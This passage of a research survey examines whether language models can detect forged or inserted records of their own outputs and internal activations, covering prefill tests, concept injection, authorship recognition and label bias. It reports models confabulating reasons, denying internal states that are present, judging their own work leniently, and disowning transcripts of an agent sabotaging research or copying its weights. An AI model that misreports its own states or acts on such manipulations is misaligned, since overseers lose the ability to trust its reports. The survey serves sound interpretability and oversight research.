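Opus never responded "not me" when asked about its own unaltered answers. If the number of unaltered answers was about the same as the number of preferences, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%. That would put $d'$ at no less than about 2.2 for inserted reasoning and openings, and about 1.2 for earlier answers. By this measure Opus separated inserted from genuine text rather well, and its low hit rates mainly reflect a strict threshold for responding "not me". Other results support this reading. Opus's balanced accuracy (the average of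 $H$ and $1-F$, as above) rose to 96% for inserted reasoning when the researchers let it reason before answering, and accuracy fell in every condition when the question didn't mention prefilling.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of inserted reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. The study had no observer control, in which a different model judges the same text, so even the good results could come from reading the text alone.

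A model can return to its usual answer without recognising that anything is wrong. In one example, the inserted answer was a manicured lawn rather than a wildflower garden. When asked for a final choice, Opus picked the wildflower garden but still treated the insertion as its own, explaining that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". Across all models and conditions, the rate of flagging an insertion and the rate of returning to the usual answer were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$).

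The gap was wider on 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. When the researchers inserted reasoning for the wrong side, Opus moved away from it in 87% of cases, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was 53%, close to chance, compared with 67% on the harmless questions. It attributed the inserted text to its own mistake or to a leading question. Counting each return to the usual answer as a sign of detection would have led to the wrong conclusion about both sets of questions.

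### Longer conversations and agent transcripts

Wang and colleagues also used transcripts of AI agents at work, which give a model more text to judge. Some showed an agent sabotaging research or copying its own weights. Opus 4.5 said "not me" about 88% of these, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus behaving that way, so they couldn't check whether it would deny real ones just as often.

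With harmless transcripts, each model's own work could serve as a control. The results depended heavily on the kind of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% on software repairs and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41% and 74%. Claude Opus 4.6 said "not me" about nearly all software repairs, including most of the successful ones it had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had worked.

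A flaw in the test software gave Opus 4.5 another cue. When the software reloaded answers by GPT-5.2, it added a tag containing a message identifier, which the researchers couldn't see in their normal view. Opus sometimes cited the tag as evidence of tampering. On the chats, removing the tags caused a 24-percentage-point change in how often Opus attributed the text to another source. Anyone who runs this kind of test should therefore check the exact text that reaches the model.

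In a more controlled experiment, 14 models read the same 198 conversations, and in some copies another model's text replaced one of the assistant's turns. Each model was asked how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that turn. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a $d'$ of 1.20. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious. The conversations came from public datasets, so the models under test had not written the original turns either. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can detect a replaced turn by noticing that it doesn't match the others. Evidence of self-knowledge would have to exceed this baseline, which is demanding at a $d'$ of 1.20.

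When the researchers just asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, including members of the same team, described the ability as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely spontaneous. The later paper supports that description, although Opus 4.5's results on the preference questions show that the ability can be fairly precise under the right conditions.

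### Recognising text outside its conversation

A tester can also show a model a finished text and ask who wrote it. If the model did write it, it often no longer has the original conversation, so its predictions for each word differ from those it made while writing. Improbable words are then a less reliable sign that someone else wrote the text.

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and then had the same model or another one change part of it. The model that wrote the story had to find the change. Across 36,000 stories and six frontier models, the writing models consistently did better than chance, but accuracy varied greatly between pairs of models. It was lower for longer stories and for changes near the beginning or end. If models find changes by noticing improbable text, that could explain why early changes are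 hard to find, since a model has little earlier text to base its predictions on, but it can't explain the difficulty near the end, where the model has the most.

Recognising a whole text is harder. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then said whether it had written each of the 2,000 texts. Always answering "no" would be correct 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

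Those averages don't prove that the models had no ability, because a model that claims no texts loses only 10 points, while one that makes false claims can lose up to 90. A model that claimed half of its own texts and a fifth of the others would have a $d'$ of 0.84 but an accuracy of only 77%. A second task, in which the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, gives stronger evidence of failure. They were right 10–11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Some of these errors may come from the models' beliefs about the names on the list more than from their judgment of the writing. For example, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

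An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), found that a much smaller model had a weak ability to recognize its own writing. When shown one text at a time, the chat version of Llama 3 8B correctly judged whether it had written the text 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The base version, which had not gone through chat training, couldn't do the task, which suggests that chat training may teach a model something about its own writing. The researchers also found a direction in the chat model's activations that corresponded to claiming or denying authorship.

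Activations may contain more information about authorship than a model's answers convey. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) altered a model's activations while it wrote, which left a faint fingerprint in the text. They could then identify the author with over 98% accuracy from the activations of a model reading that text. Because the fingerprint was deliberate, this figure doesn't measure how well the method would work on ordinary writing.

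### Which cue the verdicts follow

An inserted passage can stand out because it is improbable, because its style is unfamiliar, or because its opinion conflicts with the model's preference. These cues usually occur together, since unfamiliar phrases and conflicting opinions are also less probable. Wang and colleagues separated style from opinion by having other models reword the inserted texts without changing the opinion, and by comparing texts that opposed the model's preference with texts that matched it.

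The table gives their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. A ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%.

| Model | Flagging: opposed opinion | Flagging: reworded by another model | Returning to usual answer: opposed opinion | Returning to usual answer: reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
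| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 (not significant) | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 (not significant) | 13.5 | 0.6 |

Style affected whether the Claude models flagged a text more than disagreement did, but disagreement largely determined whether they returned to their usual answer. In Gemini 3 Flash, disagreement affected flagging and rewording did not.

Another test confirms that disagreement alone seldom made Opus flag a text. The researchers gave the writer of the insertions five of Opus's genuine answers to imitate. The resulting texts still argued against Opus's preferences, but Opus's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Opus was also no more likely to flag a text when its preference was firmer, although it then returned to that preference more often.

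Opus mentioned style when explaining its verdicts on 77% of the inserted openings it detected and 69% of the earlier answers. For inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. That explanation is doubtful, because the published examples of genuine answers in this condition contain the same tag, and Opus had accepted all the genuine answers when it replied without reasoning.

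Rewording by another model makes a text both less familiar in style and less probable, so either change could explain the strong effect on the Claude models. Some evidence suggests that low probability alone isn't enough to make a model flag a text. A text that argues against a firm preference should be less probable than one that argues against a weak preference, yet Opus didn't flag it more often. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of insertions written entirely in capital letters, which it would be very unlikely to write itself, but 96% of those written in a babyish internet dialect. Llama 3 8B's choices between two texts correlated only weakly and inconsistently with how probable it found each text.

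The best evidence for a cue in the stored states is still Lindsey's experiment with the misplaced word "bread", which Claude accepted once he had planted a matching concept in its earlier activations. To test improbability more directly, a tester could compare the probability of an inserted passage $x$ under the model being tested with its probability under another model in the same context:

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{other}}(x \mid \text{context}) - \ln p_{\text{tested}}(x \mid \text{context})$$

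A high $\Delta$ means that the passage is probable under the other model but improbable under the model being tested. The tester could vary $\Delta$ by choosing between near-synonyms while keeping the opinion and general style the same. If the tested model flagged high-$\Delta$ passages more often and the other model did not, that would be good evidence that the tested model's verdicts use its own predictions.

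## Altering the internal state instead of the record

Editing a model's text shows how its verdict responds to the text, but not whether the verdict also depends on the model's stored activations. To test that, researchers can leave the text unchanged, alter the activations, and ask the model about its own state.

### How concept injection works

The researchers first need a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a concept. Lindsey prompted Claude models with "Tell me about" and a word such as "bread", and saved the activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words, which left roughly what is particular to bread. To inject the concept, he added the vector to the model's activations while it worked on something else:

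$$v_c = a_c - a_{\text{baseline}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,v_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation for the concept $c$, $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is the average activation for the other words, and $h_\ell$ is the model's ordinary activation at layer $\ell$. The strength $\alpha$ has to suit the model, because a value that is too low has no effect and one that is too high makes the model write gibberish.

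When a model disputes a J-lens list, either the model or the lens may be wrong, because nobody knows independently what the activation contained. But after an injection, the experimenter knows which concept they injected, at which layer and tokens, and how strongly. Control runs use the same prompt without an injection, so a reader of the transcript can't tell the two apart until the model starts writing.

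This ground truth covers only what the experimenter added. The vector may carry meanings besides the intended one, as Lindsey acknowledges, and other concepts are active in the model at the same time. Such injections also never occur in training, so the results may not apply to states that arise naturally.

### Reporting an injected thought

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. With the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials.

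A model continuously steered towards "bread" will eventually say "bread", so Lindsey counted a trial only if the model reported the thought before naming it or at the same time. He also injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the models didn't say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect an injection as an excuse to mention the word, so he told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

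The ability is narrow, and was strongest for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. The model may also invent parts of a successful report. Opus described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment has no way to check.

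### The word that Claude disowned

In Lindsey's experiment with the prefilled word "bread", the model's task is closer to judging a record. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in the answer himself with a random word. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model called "bread" an accident unless Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence.

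Lindsey ran several controls to narrow down the cause. Injecting an unrelated concept had a smaller effect, so a general disturbance can't account for the result. Injecting the matching concept later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, because an injection strong enough to overwrite the text would have made the result meaningless. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed a weaker one.

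This is the strongest sign so far that a model can use its internal states to judge a record. In the first experiment, the model reports something that is still happening as it speaks. Here it judges an earlier answer after the injection has ended, so only the stored activations differ between the two conditions. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare what the model said with what it had been about to say.

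The injection may instead have changed how Opus interpreted the sentence, so that it judged "bread" a natural response when it evaluated the question afresh. Opus would then not be recalling an intention, but its verdict would still depend on stored states that a reader of the transcript can't see.

The same result shows that someone can forge those states. Opus had not chosen "bread" in either condition, so its second verdict was wrong, and it then made up a reason why the word had occurred to it. Such a verdict tests whether a record fits the stored activations, not whether the model produced it. It could expose a forger who can edit only the text, but not one who can also edit the activations. A forged state lasts only as long as the altered cache, since recomputing the activations from the text would not restore it.

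### Noticing without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. They named the right concept far less often, in at most 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

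"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3% of its total. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, they should have produced near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Two further experiments suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate processes. In the original set-up, the model replies "Ok." to the instructions. Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the injected word, for example "Bread." This hint raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and it helped naming more at every layer. In the second experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at the later injection layers Qwen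 mentioned the right concept much less often. The likely explanation is that the model first detects something odd, and the continuing injection then makes it more likely to mention the concept.

Their controls also cast doubt on some of the apparent detections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. At one of the layers where this problem was small, in 29% of cases it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either of these, so it does have some sensitivity to them, but a raw detection rate overstates it.

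In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, detection in the early layers fell to levels similar to those for the other model.

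### From disturbance to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanisms that produce these reports in Gemma-3-27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so the work is not an independent check on his, but it uses open models that others can examine. The team broke the model's computation down into labelled features and found two groups of features that are important to these reports.

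One group, which the researchers call gates, pushes the answer towards "no" and is most active when there is no injection. The other group, in the layers just above the injection, consists of hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which responds weakly to disturbances in certain directions. Together they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no". When the researchers set the 200 strongest gates back to their values from an uninjected run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an uninjected one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases.

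This arrangement explains much of what Lederman and Mahowald observed. Many different disturbances affect the same few gates, so the gates can detect that something is unusual while losing most of the information about what it is. Naming the concept depends largely on other components in later layers. The model outputs "no" unless enough evidence accumulates, so it should rarely raise false alarms and should miss many real injections.

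The ability appears when models are trained to favour the better of two answers, often through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Before this stage, models learn to predict text and then usually to imitate good answers. The makers of OLMo-3.1-32B published a version from each stage. After the imitation stage, the model reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often in injected runs than in clean ones. After DPO, it reported them 9.8 points more often. When the researchers repeated the preference training with the better and worse answers shuffled, this advantage almost disappeared. The subject of the training examples mattered little, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning to compare answers rather than of being trained to introspect.

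Training can also hide the ability. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests, and these refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction from Gemma raised detection about sixfold at a modest cost in false alarms:

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
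|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B, moderate strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

(The Qwen and Llama figures count only coherent answers, so they are not strictly comparable with Gemma's.)

In another test, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every run. It raised detection by about 75 points on concepts not used to train it, without false alarms. They think the vector mainly amplified an existing skill rather than teaching a new one, because detection relied on largely the same layers with and without it.

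### Injections from earlier in the conversation

A record usually describes something that happened earlier, so a better test ends the injection before the model answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts only during the first exchange and removed them before asking the question. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and measured the probability of "yes" directly.

With a plain question, the injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that an experimenter who only collected answers would never notice. Adding a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and to only 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect on the probability for this question.

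The document did not help every model. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen reached a balanced accuracy of 68% even without the document when it was asked a vague question about whether some concept "seems particularly salient". But a model can answer that question correctly just because the injected concept is prominent, without noticing that anyone injected it.

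The researchers also gave Qwen a numbered, shuffled list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read the model's choice from layer 62 of 64, slightly before the output, and measured how much the choice $Y$ revealed about the injected concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the choice, $\log_2 9$ or about 3.17 bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. A model that guessed at random would score 0. The model scored 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts. It picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the correct concept and "death" 89% of the time when that was correct, but it never picked "cats" or "bread".

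In effect, the model had to pick the one true claim out of nine about its own earlier state. A lingering tendency to say "death" wouldn't produce the right number by itself, because the order of the list kept changing. This is some evidence that a model could match a readout to stored activations, but it comes from the most favourable prompt and from a layer below the output. Lederman and Mahowald object that it shows only that the injected concept persists, not that the model recognises it as part of its earlier state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

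### Confusing an injection with a prompt

Lindsey's trials had either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could do well by noticing anything out of the ordinary. This may be why models in the tests by Singh and colleagues also reported injections when a prompt had given them an obsession and nothing had been injected.

That answer is partly understandable when the only choices are "injection" and "no injection", because such a prompt resembles an injected thought more than it resembles an ordinary prompt. The researchers therefore offered manipulation through the text as a separate answer. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and answered too often that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed this version after doing fairly well on the simpler one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect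 a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, but they add that telling the two kinds of manipulation apart wouldn't prove that the models have it.

The confusion is a practical problem for records because a model may mistake the words of a pasted list for traces of its earlier processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that models can report an intervention, and they leave open whether their signal would separate the two sources. The objection is weaker against the "bread" result, where the effect depended on the concept matching the word and coming before it. A general sense of irregularity would not produce that pattern.

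### A shift in the odds of "yes"

*Introspection or entropy?*, an unreviewed forum post, offers a simpler explanation. Its author tested 14 open models with 50 concepts and measured the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". Injections tended to push the log-odds towards zero, where the two answers are equally likely. A model that starts out confident of "no" will then say "yes" more often, whatever the question. On average, the shift was about the same for questions about injected thoughts and questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

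Lindsey's control questions could have missed this. Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of a "yes" answer by 3. If they start at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice in the answers. If they start at −2, it rises from 12% to 73%.

However, the results differed widely between models. The shift was much greater for the injection question than for the factual questions in the smallest Qwen model, but the reverse was true in Qwen-32B, so one explanation may not fit all the models. A pure drift towards zero also can't make "yes" more likely than "no", yet Macar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B reported injections of the concept "trees" in 97% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections mostly lowered the odds of "yes" on factual questions in their two models, but raised them on the question about injected thoughts.

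A second test in the post is more relevant to records because it amounts to showing the model a true or false description of its current state. For example, the author injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", then asked, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the description was true.

In the comments, one of the researchers behind the *Latent Introspection* paper pointed out that the author had left the injection running while the model answered. This adds noise, and the model may name the concept correctly only because the injection directly affects its words. The mismatch test should be repeated with the injection switched off before the question. Until then, its result is consistent with the finding that many open models detect a disturbance without identifying it.

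### Denying a state that is present

A state can be active in a model without showing up in what it writes. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the concept was measurably present in the middle layers and faded to its usual level by the last layer. When he told the model not to think about the word, a weaker trace remained. A J-lens list that included "aquariums" could therefore be accurate even if the model had followed that instruction as well as it could and its text showed no sign of the word.

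A model can deny an injection even when the injection raised the probability of "yes" in layers before the last few. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where activations become word probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in runs where Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied any injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control runs. Nobody has established what causes the late drop. The effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction suggests that training is partly responsible, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this in their models.

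Sometimes the state affects behaviour but the model's answers show no sign of it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction that other researchers had identified as representing pain while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B carried out neutral tasks. He then asked the models in a new turn whether anything had changed. They could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

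An injection also alters what the model writes, and a reader might guess the state from that text. Ferrara therefore asked each question twice, once with the injected state restored over the earlier text and once with the altered text alone. The two smaller models, one of them also in a version retrained not to deny feelings, were tested in 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. The answer "pain" appeared in only one combination, where Llama chose it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without similar retraining, never chose it in 2,880 trials. Keeping the injection on during the question and answer barely helped. At about the strength used in the original pain research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

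The state was still present when the models answered. A linear probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. After Ferrara trained the two smaller models to report the state, they reported it correctly on every held-out task. The state also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials under the pain direction, but in only 16 to 29% under the sadness direction.

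One weakness is that "pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara had the models complete "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" might therefore have been right about the label. But a wrong label can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, before any retraining, answered all 17,640 times in the main experiment that nothing had changed. Joy, calm and several concrete topics did, however, leave faint traces in the probabilities of the models' answers, mostly in Qwen.

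The J-lens might miss such a state as well, since it detects only what a model tends to put into words. A probe doesn't have this limit, but someone has to know what to look for and train it. If a model rejects a probe's reading of a state that the lens can't detect, the model and the lens may both be missing it for the same reason, so their agreement would be only weak evidence that the probe is wrong.

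The detection rates also indicate how little a denial is worth. Suppose an injection is as likely as not, and the model says that it detects nothing. With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the probability that there was an injection after all is

$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{1-H}{(1-H)+(1-F)}$$

The ordinary Gemma-3-27B has a hit rate of 10.8% and no false alarms, so its denial lowers the probability that its internal state was altered only from 50% to 47%. With the refusal direction removed, a denial would lower it to 28%. A "yes" from the ordinary model would be much stronger evidence than a denial, because it never answered "yes" in a run where nothing was altered.

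## Whether models trust a record because it is said to be their own

A model can accept a false record because the prompt calls the record its own, because the person presenting it seems knowledgeable, or because the content is believable. These reasons usually occur together. For example, an auditor who invents a J-lens list and presents it as "a readout of your activations" tells the model that the record is its own, speaks with some authority, and has probably made the list believable.

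### Separating the label from the content

To separate them, the auditor needs genuine lists and fabricated ones, the latter from the same lens run on other texts. The model sees each list in three separate conversations. One says that the list comes from the model's own activations, one says that it comes from another model's, and one says nothing about the source. The labels sometimes come from the developer's system prompt and sometimes from an ordinary user. Beforehand, several other models rate how well each list fits the text. The auditor can then estimate how much each factor shifts the log-odds of acceptance:

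$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = b_0 + b_G G + b_L L + b_A (A \times L) + b_P P$$

Here $G$ is 1 for a genuine list and 0 for a fabricated one. $L$ is +1 for the label "yours", −1 for "another model's" and 0 for no label. $A$ is 1 if the label comes from the developer and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the plausibility rating.

| What drives acceptance | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The label | $b_L$ is positive, and "yours" helps false lists as much as true ones |
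| The labeller's authority | $b_A$ is positive, so the developer's labels have more effect than a user's |
| Plausibility | $b_P$ is positive, and the label makes no difference |
| Access to the original states | $b_G$ is positive even among equally plausible lists |

If labels are usually true, a model is right to give them some weight, and a positive $b_L$ shows only that it read the prompt. The auditor should therefore tell the model that a coin flip decided each label, so that any remaining effect is a bias. If each label is tested on separate records, the auditor needs about 390 records per label for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%.

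Nobody appears to have run this design on readouts. The closest experiment asks models how good something is, not whether it is genuine.

### Labels that change a rating

Models often rate their own output above that of other models, but the reason is disputed. They may recognise their own work, prefer whatever seems familiar, or produce better work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose story elements instead of writing text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

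The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for every quality on two neighbouring scores. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

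For the labelled test, they paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and called each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. The lack of a source effect partly results from the design, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own ratings. The finding that false labels changed scores as much as true ones is more informative, because a model that recognised its own selections should have discounted a label attributing them to another model. However, these selections were hard to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show that a false label would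 override a clear memory or a familiar style.

The label's effect also depended on what was being rated. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, "your own" raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points and lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. A model might likewise rate a readout as more insightful when told that it is its own, without being more likely to call it accurate.

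When a label names a real model, that model's reputation also affects the judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name "Claude" raised scores from every judge and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. False names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. Gemini scored text up to 21 points higher when it carried Claude's name, so a model's reputation can affect scores more than whether the judge is told the text is its own. An auditor should therefore write "another model" instead of naming one.

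There is less evidence on whether models trust a record more when an authority presents it. Chae and colleagues cite a study in which judges most favoured work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. Eftekharizadeh's experiment, described earlier, showed that a sentence about an expert's choice can change a model's answer in most cases. Neither experiment involved records of the model's own activity, so nobody knows whether a developer's claim about a model's activations would influence it as much.

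A prompt can change what a model treats as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. When the researchers told a model it was a different model, its preferences shifted to match that identity.

### Text in the model's own turn

A prompt can also present text as the model's own by placing it in the model's turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared this with an explicit statement of authorship. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Models became considerably more lenient when the same code appeared in their own earlier turn. This effect was strongest when the model really had written the code, and it often shrank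 or vanished when another model had written it. The code's position therefore doesn't fully explain the leniency, and models may recognise something about their own work.

A model also becomes more confident in an answer after giving it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, 2025) found this in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which became less likely to change their answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model may therefore accept an earlier answer too readily when asked a neutral question about it, and not readily enough when the question hints at an error. A fair comparison has to present genuine and fabricated records in the same kind of turn and with the same question.

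### An internal mark for "mine"

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how 25 open-weight models from 14 developers keep track of whose turn a text belongs to. They placed each of 150 neutral descriptions in three conversations, once as a message from the model, once from the user and once from the system. The wording stayed the same, so any difference in the activations came from the assigned role and its formatting.

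Let $D_{XY}$ be the distance between a model's activations for the same text in roles $X$ and $Y$, where $A$ is the assistant (the model itself), $U$ the user and $S$ the system. The researchers calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AU}+D_{AS})}$$

A low $R_A$ means that the user and system versions are close together and the model's own version is farther from both. A layer counted as carrying the mark, called a self-index, if $R_A$ was lower than the corresponding ratios for the user and system roles in at least 80% of 75 test texts. Thirteen models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth.

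The researchers then asked each model whether the message had been written by the model itself ("you"), the user or the system. Seven of the 13 models with the mark answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for text in their own turn than for text in either other role. None of the 12 models without the mark did so, and the probability of such a split arising by chance is 0.4%. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for text in its own turn and at most 7% for text in the other roles.

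To test whether the mark causes these answers, the researchers swapped it between the two roles in six of the seven models, testing one of them in two modes. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the model's version of a text differed most from the user's version. When they gave text in the model's turn the user's values along those directions, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every case. When they gave a user's message the model's values, all the models claimed it more often, by 9% to 126% of the original difference between the two roles. Changing random directions shifted the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the text's content and about arithmetic.

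Moving the mark also changed what some models did in a game, not just how they answered a question about authorship. In the game, a message stated that its writer would choose a secret number. The model should have waited for a guess if the message was in its own turn, and made a guess if it was in the user's turn. In every version of the game that the models could play reliably, at least one of the two edits shifted the model towards the other role.

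Li and colleagues describe these answers as a model recognising its own messages, but the models had not generated the texts in those conversations. In a test of records, each answer of "you" would have counted as a false acceptance. The mark shows which role the conversation assigns to a text, so anyone who can write text into the model's turn can give that text the mark.

Formatting can also have a large effect. The usual format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When the researchers left this block out, the probability of the answer "you" fell from 79% to 10% with reasoning off, although the model still identified 63% of the messages as its own when it could reason first. An auditor who rebuilds a conversation without the exact formatting could cause a model to label its own messages as someone else's.

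Researchers can similarly change whether a model claims to have written text outside its own turn. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports that adding the authorship direction mentioned earlier to the model's activations while it read a text made it more likely to claim the text, and subtracting the direction made it less likely to.

### Inserted answers that models claim to have meant

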